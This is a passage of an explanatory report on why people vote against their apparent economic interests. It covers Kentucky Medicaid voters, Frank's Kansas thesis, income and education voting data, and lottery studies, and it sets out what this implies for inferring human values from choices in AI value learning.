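# Voting against apparent self-interest, and what it implies for inferring human values from choices

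## Why do votes that seem to go against self-interest matter for AI that learns from choices?

People vote against their apparent self-interest when they back a party or candidate whose policies seem likely to make them lose income, benefits or work. The usual example is poorer people who vote for lower taxes and a smaller welfare state, but richer people who vote to raise their own taxes also fit the description. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about why people do this. Their argument also matters for value learning, a branch of AI research that aims to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, and then act on it. A vote is one such choice, and if informed observers cannot agree on what a voter wanted, a program that learns from choices faces the same difficulty.

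Angel Strong, a nurse in Jackson County, Kentucky, lost her job and the health insurance that came with it. She went onto Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the state's Democratic governor had recently expanded. In November 2015 she voted for Matt Bevin, the Republican candidate for governor, who had pledged to roll back parts of that expansion. "My religious beliefs outweigh whether or not I have insurance," she said in WFAE's *Kentucky's New Governor Could Roll Back Medicaid, Even As State Benefits* (2015). Like Bevin, she opposed abortion and gay marriage.

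That sounds like a moral priority. But an observer who saw only Strong's ballot could explain her vote in other ways. It could have been an error, since Doug Justice, who helped people in the county sign up for insurance, suspected that many had not understood what might happen to Medicaid. It could also have been party loyalty, since 83 per cent of the county's registered voters were Republicans, according to Louisville Public Media (2015). Or she could have voted out of concern for the wider community, since she thought that too many people around her relied on the government and hoped that Bevin, a former businessman, would revive the local economy. The vote could even have been a protest, as it partly was for Dennis Blackburn, a laid-off mechanic in another Kentucky county. He voted for Bevin partly because he was weary of career politicians, and said two days later that without his public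 insurance he could probably die.

There is a further possibility, which is that the observer has the voter's interests wrong. Strong expected to find work soon and leave Medicaid. If she was right, a cut would have cost her little. Even the pledge was a moving target. Bevin had promised to end the expansion, then from July denied ever having said so and talked of a version modelled on Indiana's, with premiums and co-payments, as Kentucky Health News' *National reporting on Bevin's health-care plans is generally good* recounts. What a voter was voting for depended on when the voter had been listening. (The county's result is no help here either. Half of its residents were on Medicaid, but only 2,771 of 9,846 registered voters turned out, so nobody can tell from the totals how the enrollees voted.)

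Strong's position is not rare. In May 2025 the health research organisation KFF (2025) found that 27 per cent of Medicaid enrollees under 65 were Republicans or leaned that way, and that 76 per cent of those worried that large federal cuts would make it harder for their families to get or afford care. But not all such voters had weighed the cuts as Strong did. KFF's *The Debate Over Federal Medicaid Cuts* (2025) reports on five focus groups, three of them with enrollees who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. None of the Trump voters had heard of the proposals in Congress to reduce Medicaid spending, and participants in all the groups opposed them. Five focus groups cannot represent millions of voters, but they show that two people on Medicaid can vote the same way for quite different reasons.

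By November 2026, the changes to Medicaid had become law, but work requirements for millions of enrollees had not yet taken effect, according to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026). Fortiér's *How Medicaid affected one California House race* (2026) reports that a Republican in California's Central Valley lost by a large margin that month, after fending off challengers for years in a district with many people on Medicaid. Voters may have switched sides after learning of the cuts late, but an ordinary midterm swing against the president's party would produce the same result.

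### Frank's thesis and the economists' expectation

The journalist Thomas Frank gave the best-known account of the puzzle in *What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2004). He begins with a county on the Great Plains, then the poorest in the United States, where George W. Bush won more than 80 per cent of the vote in 2000. Frank calls this a "derangement". In his account, conservative politicians campaign on abortion, gun control, offensive art and the contempt of liberal elites for ordinary people, and working-class voters who are angry about these things elect them. Once in office, the politicians cut taxes on capital and inheritance, weaken unions and deregulate industry, but the culture changes little. "Vote to stop abortion; receive a rollback in capital gains taxes," Frank writes. The voters are disappointed but still angry, and they vote the same way two years later.

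Frank claims that these voters put culture above money, and that in doing so they get their own interests wrong. The first claim could be true without the second. Frank tells of a friend's father, a union teacher and devout Catholic, who decided in the early 1990s that the sanctity of the fetus outweighed everything else and now votes for the most right-wing Republicans on the ballot. That man may know exactly what he gives up by voting this way. Frank's better reason for calling such votes a mistake is that the politicians never delivered on culture, but that no longer holds for abortion. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and many states banned it, so people who had voted on that issue for thirty years got much of what they had voted for.

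People also disagree about which party is good for a worker's wallet. At a Kansas City gun show, Frank saw a bumper sticker comparing working people who support Democrats to chickens who support Colonel Sanders. The car's owner presumably saw no conflict between voting Republican and looking after himself. Frank also blames the Democrats for neglecting blue-collar voters while courting affluent professionals, a charge he repeats in *On the Uses of Expertise* (2020). This weakens his first claim more than he seems to notice. If neither party offers workers much economically, they have little left to vote on except culture, so their votes don't show that they care more about culture than money. Bartels (2006) separately disputes Frank's account of how working-class voters moved, finding in *What's the Matter with What's the Matter with Kansas?* that the shift happened almost entirely in the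 South.

Behind the surprise at Kansas lies an expectation that economists have made precise. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, modelled a society whose members vote on how much income to redistribute. In its simplest form, the government taxes all income at a single rate $t$ and hands the money back in equal shares. If average income is $\bar{y}$, everyone receives $t\bar{y}$. A person with income $y$ pays $ty$, so that person's net gain is

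$$t(\bar{y} - y).$$

Suppose the average income is 60,000 dollars and the revenue from a 20 per cent tax is shared equally. Someone who earns 30,000 pays 6,000 and gets back 12,000, while someone who earns 120,000 pays 24,000 and gets back the same amount. Everyone who earns less than the average gets back more than they pay.

The poor don't then vote for a tax of 100 per cent because people work less as taxes rise, which lowers the average income that pays for the transfers. A self-interested voter wants the rate to rise until the gain from a little more tax, $\bar{y} - y$, equals the loss from the shrinking average, $-t\,d\bar{y}/dt$. For anyone at or above the average, the best rate is zero. Under majority rule, the decisive voter is in the middle of the income distribution, and since a few very high incomes pull the average above the middle, a majority should want some redistribution.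 In Meltzer and Richard's summary, the size of government depends on the ratio of average income to the decisive voter's income.

This prediction implies that more unequal societies should have larger governments, but Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that the data often contradict this. The model assumes that voters care only about their own consumption and leisure, understand what the tax does, and vote only on that tax. A low-income voter who opposes redistribution must violate at least one of these assumptions, but an observer can't tell which one from the vote.

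### From a choice to a reward function

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a way to work out what people want without asking them, now called revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when the same money would have bought oranges, the shopper has revealed a preference for apples. The economist then checks that the choices are consistent, meaning that the same shopper doesn't later buy oranges when the apples are still affordable. Given enough consistent choices, the economist can rank all the options and assign each a number, called its utility, that is higher for more preferred options. Using this method, we can infer from Strong's ballot that she ranked Bevin above his opponent, but we can't yet infer anything about her preferences on Medicaid.

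Value learning uses the same idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes with numbers, and a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. This works for chess but works badly for "do what people want", because nobody knows how to write that rule down. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out methods for doing this when the observed behaviour is optimal.

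Suppose someone walks home every evening by a longer route through a park. A program that learns from choices considers many possible reward functions, works out what a person pursuing each one would do, and keeps those under which no other route scores higher than the park route. It rejects a reward for getting home quickly, but keeps a reward for trees and a penalty for traffic noise. It also keeps a useless reward function that scores every outcome at zero, since under it all routes are equally good.

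People also slip up, so researchers usually drop the requirement that behaviour be optimal and put a decision model in its place, meaning an assumed link between what people want and what they do. The most common one in AI alignment, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

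The probability of choosing option $c$ grows with its expected utility, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a voter rates candidate A one unit of utility above candidate B. At $\beta = 0$, the voter chooses A 50 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the two options have weights of about 2.72 and 1, so the voter chooses A 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$.

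A learning system uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses about Strong. Either her faith counts for more, which makes Bevin one unit better than his opponent, or her insurance does, which makes him one unit worse. After she votes for Bevin, the system should be 73 per cent confident that faith counts for more if $\beta$ is 1, and 95 per cent confident if $\beta$ is 3. Her vote is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the value of $\beta$ that the programmer assumed.

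Both hypotheses assume that Strong knew what Bevin would do. A third hypothesis, that the voter cares most about insurance but believes the candidate will leave it alone, can explain the vote just as well. A few of the Trump voters in KFF's focus groups did not believe that he would go through with the cuts. The Boltzmann formula allows only for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices, whereas a false belief biases choices in the same direction every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the formula because people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. Given more ballots from a misinformed voter, a system that relies on the formula would become more confident in the wrong answer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann also proved in 2018 that choices alone cannot determine a person's values.

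Votes that seem to go against self-interest matter even if no AI ever learns from ballots, because AI developers also treat choices as evidence of what people value. Developers do this when they train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and designers of recommender systems do it when they take a click as a sign of what the user finds rewarding. Votes are a useful case because social scientists have studied them closely. For most of the choices that AI systems learn from, nobody asked the person why they made them.

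### Three steps from a ballot to an action

Going from Strong's ballot to something an AI system should do for her takes three inferences, which people often treat as one.

The first inference goes from the choice to a preference. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, treats this as the "inversion problem". In its example, a smart pantry records someone eating Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers that the person prefers them. In fact, the person would rather eat better but gives in to habit. Votes can also mislead because one vote almost never decides an election. For that reason, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2025) suggests in *Do Voters Pursue Their Economic Self-Interest?* that people may vote to support their "team" or affirm their cultural identity. Someone who votes for either reason has not shown which candidate's policies they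 would rather live under.

Even if Strong really did prefer Bevin, inferring her values from that preference is a further step. A preference in this sense only ranks two options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without the reasons behind it, nobody can say how it will carry over to new options. Strong gave two reasons: her religious beliefs and her view that too many people live off the government. Bevin appealed to both. If a candidate opposed abortion but wanted to expand Medicaid, those reasons would conflict, and her 2015 vote doesn't show how she would choose between them. Frankel adds that a person can consistently oppose a benefit on principle and still draw it while it exists, if they want everyone to give it up together. A system that saw only that person's Medicaid enrollment and vote might wrongly judge them hypocritical or foolish.

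The last inference goes from values to what an AI should do, and better data about Strong would not settle it. Suppose an assistant knew her values perfectly and she asked for help with her Medicaid renewal form. It would be absurd to refuse because she had voted for a man who wanted to shrink the programme. It is less clear whether the assistant should volunteer that his plans might end her cover, or give any weight to the roughly half a million other Kentuckians who had gained insurance in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than try to match anyone's preferences. Even someone who rejects that view needs some principle for how the assistant should act, because a description of what Strong values does not include one.

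To build a decision model that fits real voters, a developer needs to know how common each explanation is, so the report first covers the evidence on four questions about voters: whether poorer voters go against their material interests more than richer ones do, whether people vote on their own finances or the country's, whether values and group identity outweigh money, and how many of these votes rest on mistaken beliefs. The later questions are about inferring values from votes, starting with how much anyone can learn about a person from a single ballot.

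## Do poorer voters go against their material interests more than richer voters do?

Whether a vote costs the voter money depends on what the observer counts. Suppose a factory worker earns 30,000 dollars a year in a country where the average income is 60,000. Party A would raise income tax by five percentage points and share out the revenue equally. In Meltzer and Richard's model, the worker gains 5 per cent of the difference between the average income and her own, or 1,500 dollars a year. Party B would leave taxes alone but put a tariff on imports. Her employer would then face less foreign competition and pay her 2,500 dollars more.

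On this year's taxes and benefits alone, she loses 1,500 dollars by voting for B. If wages are included, she gains 1,000 dollars. But tariffs also raise prices. If everything she buys costs 4 per cent more and she spends her whole 30,000, she pays an extra 1,200 dollars, which makes A better for her again, by 200 dollars. Her age matters too. If she is an apprentice who will earn 80,000 dollars in an average year of her career, A's tax plan brings her 1,500 dollars now but costs her 1,000 a year over her working life.

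Commentators who say that people vote against their interests have usually done only the first of these calculations. A programmer who wanted a learning system to separate mistaken votes from sensible ones would also have to choose among them.

"More" is also ambiguous. In the same country, someone with an income of 120,000 dollars who votes for A gives up 3,000 dollars. That is twice what the worker gives up in transfers by voting for B, but it is a smaller share of income, 2.5 per cent compared with her 5 per cent. Polls are poor at measuring the size of these sacrifices, but much better at counting how often people at each income level back the party whose tax and benefit plans would probably cost them money.

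On that count, the puzzle was about equally large among the poorest and richest voters when Frank's book came out. *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (Gelman, Shor and colleagues, 2007) cites 2004 exit polls in which Bush won 36 per cent of voters with incomes under 15,000 dollars and 62 per cent of those with incomes above 200,000. If Democratic benefits suited the poor and Republican tax cuts suited the rich, then about 36 per cent of the poorest voters, the group Frank wrote about, and 38 per cent of the richest voted against their own finances.

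### Jobs, wages and prices

Governments can raise a worker's income without sending her a cheque. They can set a higher minimum wage, strengthen unions, keep out imports or guarantee jobs. Economists call this predistribution, because it changes what people earn before the government taxes them, whereas redistribution works through taxes and transfers. Kuziemko, Longuet-Marx and Naidu (2023), in *Compensate the Losers?*, find that Americans with more education are more opposed to predistribution, while education makes almost no difference to support for taxes and transfers. Neither pattern has changed much since the 1940s. (In an earlier abstract, Kuziemko and colleagues reported that the more educated favoured redistribution more. The revised result is weaker, but in neither version do people with less education want transfers more than graduates do.)

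So a worker who shrugs at a bigger tax credit may still care a great deal about money, and simply want it as wages.

Kuziemko and colleagues argue that the Democrats stopped offering it that way. Since the 1970s, the number of predistribution bills introduced by Democratic Speakers of the House has halved. In 1968, unions supplied 90 per cent of the money the party received from political action committees, through which American interest groups fund campaigns. By 1980, after new laws made it easier for companies to give this way, the unions' share had fallen to 40 per cent. Less-educated voters began to leave the party in the 1970s.

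The timing fits, but many other things happened in the 1970s, so I put more weight on the evidence about the New Democrats, a faction more conservative than other Democrats on both predistribution and social issues.

From the 1970s to the 1990s, these candidates did better than other Democrats among educated voters, both in surveys and in congressional elections. Social issues alone can't explain this, because if graduates had been joining the party for its social liberalism, these candidates should have put them off.

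The argument is weaker on why the voters who left went to the Republicans, who were not known for supporting strong unions and high minimum wages. A worker whose party stops fighting for her wages has lost a reason to vote for it. She then loses less by voting Republican than she used to, but she doesn't necessarily gain. She may also be wrong about what a tariff or a minimum wage would do to her income.

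Prices gave some voters a more direct reason to vote Republican in 2024. According to Newsday's report on AP VoteCast, a large survey of voters for the Associated Press, Trump won decisively among people who said their family finances were "falling behind". That group had grown from about two in ten voters in 2020 to about three in ten. He also won more than half of those very concerned about the cost of food and housing. A low-paid voter who blamed the Democrats for her grocery bill could vote for Trump with her own budget in mind, even if she was on Medicaid.

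Two years later, the economy hurt the Republicans instead, according to CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem* (Abbott, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of voters that year called the economy poor or not so good. Neither result shows that voters were right about which party would lower prices.

### Does class mean income or education?

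Bartels tested Frank's thesis on the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys, and his answer depended heavily on whom he counted as working class. Among white voters without college degrees, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 5.9 percentage points between 1952 and 2004. The fall was 19.7 points in the South and 1.0 in the rest of the country. Southern whites had voted overwhelmingly Democratic under segregation, and Bartels attributes their departure to the party's support for civil rights in the 1960s. When non-white voters without degrees are included, the national Democratic share rose by two points.

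Income increasingly divided these white voters without degrees. Among those in the top third of the national income distribution, Democratic support fell by 14.6 points over the period. In the bottom third it rose by 4.5 points, which could be chance. But among bottom-third voters outside the South, the part of the country Frank was writing about, it rose by 11.2 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

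Bartels also asked which issues counted most. He put each voter's opinions on scales from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal), and estimated how strongly each opinion predicted a Democratic vote when the others stayed the same. These are his estimates for white voters from 1984 to 2004:

| Issue | Without a degree | With a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending and services | 1.47 | 2.28 |
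| Government jobs and living standards | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Abortion | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| Women's role | 0.29 | 0.89 |

For example, a voter without a degree might have a 50 per cent chance of voting Democratic. If she moved from the most conservative position on abortion to the most liberal, and nothing else about her changed, that chance would rise to 71 per cent. The same move on government spending would raise it to 93 per cent. For a graduate who also started at 50 per cent, the move on abortion would raise it to 89 per cent.

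Most of the numbers are higher for graduates because their opinions predict their votes better in general, so it is fairer to compare abortion with spending within each group. Abortion has 38 per cent of the weight of spending among voters without degrees and 53 per cent among graduates, which still supports Bartels's point. In a longer list of fifteen issues for 2004, gun control ranked fifth among voters without degrees and abortion ranked thirteenth.

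This is good evidence against the idea that cultural issues had displaced economic ones for working-class voters. It is much weaker evidence that they were voting for their own material interests, because people's opinions about government spending may not match their stake in it. Someone who thinks the government wastes money may vote on that opinion and lose benefits as a result. White voters without degrees in 2004 were somewhat more likely to place themselves closer to the Republicans on spending and government jobs, and closer to the Democrats on abortion, which is the reverse of what Frank claimed. But on Meltzer and Richard's assumptions, the poorer of these voters should have wanted more redistribution, and Bartels's results don't explain why some of them didn't.

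Frank's reply mostly disputed Bartels's definition of class. The first version of Bartels's paper counted people in the bottom third of incomes as working class. Frank objected that this group includes retired people and graduates in their first jobs, and leaves out many union members who earn close to the national median. His objection is fair, and it applies the lifetime yardstick again, since someone with a low income this year can have been comfortable for decades or may soon be. Frank proposed defining class by education instead, or by whether people call themselves working class. On either measure, white working-class voters backed Bush in 2004.

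Bartels adopted the education measure for the 2006 paper with some irritation. He pointed out that Frank's book had described a class difference in the "material, economic sense", and that white people without degrees were not especially poor. Among white people without degrees who voted in 2004, 40 per cent had family incomes above $60,000. Bush beat Kerry by about 20 points among all white voters without degrees, but by less than two points among those in the bottom third of incomes.

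Later elections supported Frank's claim about the trend. He cites a 2009 paper by David Brady and two other sociologists, who defined class by occupation and found that white working-class men had moved sharply towards the Republicans since 1992, and not only in the South. According to Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, white voters without degrees were backing Republicans by two to one by 2016, while white graduates had been moving the other way. Bartels's earlier finding that there had been no consistent difference between the two groups since 1980 no longer holds.

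Frank is right about the trend, but that doesn't show that working-class voters go against their material interests. The more people on decent incomes his working class includes, the less obvious it is that voting for lower taxes hurts them.

### Why rich states mislead about rich people

In the elections that Gelman and colleagues studied, richer Americans voted more Republican than poorer ones, both within states and across the country. Part of the confusion about this comes from electoral maps, which show that Democrats have tended to win the richer states since the 1990s and Republicans the poorer ones. That makes it easy to picture a typical Democrat as rich and a typical Republican as poor.

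An invented country with two states of 100 voters each shows how this can happen. Poor voters earn 30,000 dollars and rich voters earn 120,000. The average income is 48,000 dollars in Lowland, where 80 voters are poor, and 102,000 in Highland, where 20 are poor.

| | Poor voters | Of whom Republican | Rich voters | Of whom Republican | Republican share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 16 (80%) | 56% |
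| Highland | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 36 (45%) | 42% |
| Both states | 100 | 46 (46%) | 100 | 52 (52%) | 49% |

Lowland, the poorer state, votes Republican and Highland votes Democratic, but within each state the rich are more likely than the poor to vote Republican. Someone who saw only the last column would get the relation between income and voting backwards. They would also miss that the two kinds of contrary voter are almost equally common, with 46 poor people voting Republican and 48 rich people voting Democratic.

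(State and county totals do sometimes pin down what individuals did. In the Great Plains county where Frank begins, fewer than 20 in every 100 voters opposed Bush. If 40 of the 100 were poor, then more than half of the poor voters must have backed him, even if every one of his opponents was poor. But that is a fact about one very lopsided county.)

Gelman and colleagues estimated the real pattern from surveys of more than 100,000 people around the 2000 and 2004 elections. In their model, the probability that a person in state $s$ votes Republican is

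$$\Pr(\text{Republican}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_s + \beta_s x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the person's income group, from −2 for the poorest to 2 for the richest, $\alpha_s$ is the state's general lean, and the slope $\beta_s$ measures how strongly income predicts the vote there. In the poorest states, the slope was about 0.4. In a state with that slope and no lean, 31 per cent of the poorest group and 69 per cent of the richest would vote Republican. In the richest states the slope was close to zero, so income hardly helped to predict a person's vote.

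Race accounts for about half of this difference between states. Black Americans are poorer on average, live disproportionately in poorer states and mostly vote Democratic. When Gelman and colleagues excluded black respondents, the slope fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 in the poorest states and stayed near zero in the richest.

Gelman and colleagues ask in their subtitle what is the matter with Connecticut, and on these results its rich voters are harder to explain than Mississippi's poor ones. Poor people in Mississippi mostly voted as the tax-and-benefit sum predicts, although over 30 per cent of the poorest group there still voted Republican. Rich people in Connecticut voted Democratic nearly as often as their poorer neighbours did. Gelman and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that a state's average income may be a proxy for how secular or cosmopolitan it is. Benjamin Enke, Mattias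 Polborn and Alex Wu have since argued that people give moral values more weight in their votes as they get richer.

Gelman and colleagues also offer a good explanation for why the wrong picture lasted. Richer counties leaned slightly Democratic in Maryland, Virginia, New York and California, where many national journalists live, but leaned Republican in Oklahoma, Texas and Mississippi.

### The 2024 and 2026 elections

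Since 2004, education has come to divide American voters more sharply, while the poor and the rich have come to vote more alike.

The best evidence for 2024 comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which checked turnout records because some people tell pollsters that they voted when they didn't. Pew surveyed 8,942 citizens and counted them as voters only if they said that they had voted and at least one of three commercial databases of state records confirmed it. Graduates favoured Kamala Harris by 16 points, and people without degrees favoured Trump by 14. The gap between graduates and non-graduates was large among white voters, smaller among Hispanic voters and negligible among black voters.

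In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats gained among both graduates and non-graduates, but early estimates differ on whether the gap between the two groups narrowed. Abbott compares two of these estimates. The New York Times, which combines polls, precinct results and turnout records, finds that the gap shrank from 28 points to 22, while the Associated Press's survey shows it growing to 31. Both show Democrats winning graduates by about 26 points, but the Times has them winning voters without degrees by 4 points and the AP has them losing those voters by about 5.

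*Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (Conley and Jin, 2026) describes a single large poll that the firm SSRS ran for several news organisations. ABC News has figures very close to the AP's, but both sets may come from this poll, so they may not support each other independently. Validated records for 2026 will take months to arrive. Among white voters, the change was small even in the Times figures, which Hopkins uses: Democrats gained seven points among those without degrees and five among graduates.

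Income tells a different story. The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024* (2025) compares Pew's results with AP VoteCast's. Between 2020 and 2024, graduates and non-graduates swung towards Trump by almost the same amount, but the poorest voters swung much further. Biden had won the lowest income group by 19 points in Pew's data and 9 in VoteCast's. Harris won it by one point in the first and lost it by two in the second. She won the highest income group in both, by five and seven points. (The surveys disagree about whether she did better there than Biden, so the often-repeated claim that the rich were still moving towards the Democrats in 2024 is shakier than it sounds.)

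ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) has the most detailed income figures for 2026, with answers from 78,247 voters. The table compares them with the 2024 House vote from ABC News' *National Exit Poll*, which had only 5,006 answers on income.

| Family income | 2024 Democratic | 2024 Republican | 2026 Democratic | 2026 Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 48% | 47% | 58% | 39% |
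| $30,000–49,999 | 47% | 52% | 54% | 43% |
| $50,000–99,999 | 45% | 54% | 53% | 46% |
| $100,000–199,999 | 50% | 49% | 53% | 46% |
| $200,000 or more | 51% | 46% | 57% | 41% |

Democrats won 60 per cent of voters with incomes of 300,000 dollars or more in 2026. Some reports give 59 per cent for the poorest group and 61 for the richest, perhaps from a later update. The party did best among the poorest and richest voters. Pew Research Center's *Partisanship by family income, home ownership, union membership and veteran status* (2024) had found the same pattern in voters' party loyalties. If the 2026 electorate is divided at 100,000 dollars, the difference disappears, with Democrats ahead by 54 to 44 in both groups.

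Richer voters now go against their material interests more often than poorer voters do, if those interests are measured by taxes and benefits. In 2026, 39 per cent of the poorest group voted Republican, while 60 per cent of the richest voted Democratic. The contrast is exaggerated because 2026 was a good year for Democrats, but even in 2024, a bad year for them, the richest group was slightly more Democratic than the poorest in both Pew's data and the exit poll.

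This measure is crude at high incomes, though. If a party promises to raise taxes only on incomes above $400,000, someone earning $220,000 can vote for it and pay nothing extra. The gains of 2026 also don't show that poorer Republicans changed their minds, because turnout differed too. Abbott cites a Blue Rose Research estimate that 56 per cent of Harris's 2024 voters turned out again, compared with 47 per cent of Trump's. The poorest Americans are the least likely to be counted in any of these figures, because nonvoters have lower incomes than voters.

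Education also complicates the income figures. In 2026, Democrats won 43 per cent of voters whose education ended with high school and 66 per cent of those with advanced degrees, a far wider gap than any in the income table. Since graduates tend to earn more, their support for Democrats could be hiding a tendency for higher earners to vote Republican among people with similar education. White voters without degrees showed that tendency in 2004, when Kerry won 49 per cent of the poorest third and 30 per cent of the richest. ABC's figures don't break income down by education, so we can't tell from them whether it still holds. But the education gap doesn't by itself show that anyone is voting against their interests. A plumber on 150,000 dollars who votes Republican and a librarian on 45,000 who votes Democratic both fit the gap, and both are voting for the party whose tax plans would probably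 leave them better off.

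## Do voters respond to their own finances or to the country's?

A vote can serve a person's financial interests without being motivated by them. A plumber who votes Republican may save on his taxes but have chosen the party for its position on guns. To find out whether financial interests affect votes, researchers have to compare how people with more at stake vote with how otherwise similar people with less at stake do. For decades, these comparisons mostly found no difference between the two groups.

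### Why many researchers thought self-interest hardly mattered

In 1980, the psychologist David Sears and three colleagues compared Americans' circumstances with their presidential votes and their views on unemployment, health insurance, school busing and crime. A person's own stake in these issues predicted very little, while party, ideology and racial prejudice predicted a lot. According to *Selfish and Cooperative Voting* (DeScioli, Cho and colleagues, 2018), Sears's group suggested that people learn to put the collective good first in politics and their own good first in private life.

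Around 1990, Sears and Carolyn Funk, and Jack Citrin and Donald Green, reviewed the research and reached much the same conclusion, but with exceptions. Self-interest does have a visible effect when the stakes are large, clear and certain. The usual example is California's Proposition 13, which limited property taxes in 1978. Homeowners could estimate their savings, and they supported the measure more than renters did. A factory worker would find it much harder to estimate the effect of a tariff.

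The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *A Little Evidence I'm Wrong About Voter Motivation*, writing that the self-interest theory "virtually never works". He puts the correlation between income and party in the United States at about 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Caplan became a little less sure after the 2004 exit polls, which showed Bush doing much better among the rich than among the poor. But he points out that Bush's share hardly changed between incomes of $50,000 and $200,000, and that very few families earn more than that.

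But some voters who lower Caplan's correlation may still be thinking of their pay, such as a steelworker who votes Republican for the tariffs or a well-paid professor who votes Democratic for the research grants.

### Weeden and Kurzban's reply

Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think that researchers missed much of people's self-interest by looking only at taxes and spending. Their essay *What's the Matter with Kansas? Nothing* starts with experiments in which employers replied positively to CVs with stereotypically white names markedly more often than to identical CVs with stereotypically black names. So a white applicant who would struggle in a fair contest gains when the government enforces discrimination law weakly, even if the country as a whole loses. Weeden and Kurzban find that less-educated Americans are especially likely to hold views that favour their own group. Less-educated Christians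 tend to favour school prayer, for example, and less-educated people born in the United States tend to oppose immigration.

They extend the argument to sex and family life. People who want to party and put off having children are better off when nobody stops or shames them. People trying to keep a marriage together and raise several children may find it harder when everyone around them is sleeping around. In a study that followed Americans from their teens to their late twenties, many from religious homes took up the freer way of life, and the overwhelming majority of those stopped going to church regularly. This counts against the usual explanation that conservative views on these matters come from a religious upbringing.

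On this account, low-income churchgoers in Kansas are moderately liberal on redistribution but conservative on discrimination and family life, and no party offers that combination. Even if they cared only about themselves, the choice between parties could be close.

Hiring affects people's pay, so it belongs among their material interests. The argument about marriage is harder to accept as an argument about interests, because an ingenious observer can find an interest behind almost any opinion. If all of those interests counted, no vote could ever be evidence against self-interest. The pattern in education may also arise because schooling changes what people think about immigration or same-sex marriage.

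In their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014), Weeden and Kurzban also object to how researchers analyse surveys. Suppose that 70 per cent of poor people and 40 per cent of rich people favour redistribution, purely because of what each group would gain or lose. Among both rich and poor, 80 per cent of those who favour it vote for the left, as do 30 per cent of those who don't. Then 65 per cent of the poor and 50 per cent of the rich vote for the left, and self-interest accounts for the whole 15-point gap. But a researcher who "controls for" opinions of redistribution, by comparing only people who share them, will find that rich and poor vote identically and report that income has no effect. Studies that test people's stakes alongside their party and ideology, as Sears's did, run this risk.

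Leaving out people's opinions can cause the opposite mistake and overstate the effect of money on their votes. This would occur if people got their opinions from their parents and those opinions merely happened to go with income. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the income or the opinions came first. Studying people who received money at random would help.

### Lottery winners and Uruguay's poor

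Lotteries do hand out money at random. In *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006), Doherty, Gerber and Green interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern US state between 1983 and 2000, and compared winners of larger and smaller sums. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes, which fall on what rich people leave when they die, and marginally more hostile to redistribution. Their broader views about inequality and the role of government were much the same as those of people who had won less. Caplan, in *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, quotes the finding that the estimates leaned in the unexpected direction on three of four general questions about social hierarchy.

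A modest change in outlook would have been easy to miss with only 342 winners. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, ran a much larger version in Sweden, with answers from 3,362 lottery players who had won a total of $277 million. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not answer with their prizes in mind.

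Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritances. The effect was about the size that one would predict from the ordinary difference in opinion between richer and poorer Swedes. That suggests that rich people oppose these taxes largely because they are rich, and not because of their schooling or their parents. (Sweden had abolished its wealth and inheritance taxes years before the survey in 2016, so the winners were not even reacting to a bill that was about to arrive.)

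Brännlund and colleagues found no statistically significant change in winners' views on redistribution or privatisation, or in where they placed themselves between left and right, although most of the estimates leaned to the right. They also found some sign that winners moved towards right-wing parties. The prizes did not seem to change winners' moral values or their belief that hard work leads to success. This complicates value learning, because a program that compared a winner's opinions on inheritance tax before and after the prize might infer that she had come to care less about equality, when the only change was in how much the tax would cost her.

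A lottery prize doesn't come from the government, so these studies can't show whether voters reward a government that helps them. A programme in Uruguay allows a better test. A left-wing coalition took power in March 2005 and quickly set up PANES, a temporary scheme for the poorest households. It paid about 70 dollars a month, more than half of what applicants said they had been living on, and about 70 per cent of recipients also got a card for buying food. Officials predicted each household's income from such things as housing and schooling, and gave the money to those whose predicted income fell below a cut-off.

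Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, compared households just below the cut-off with households just above it, which were almost equally poor. In simplified form, they estimated

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \mathbf{1}(N_i < 0) + f(N_i) + u_i$$

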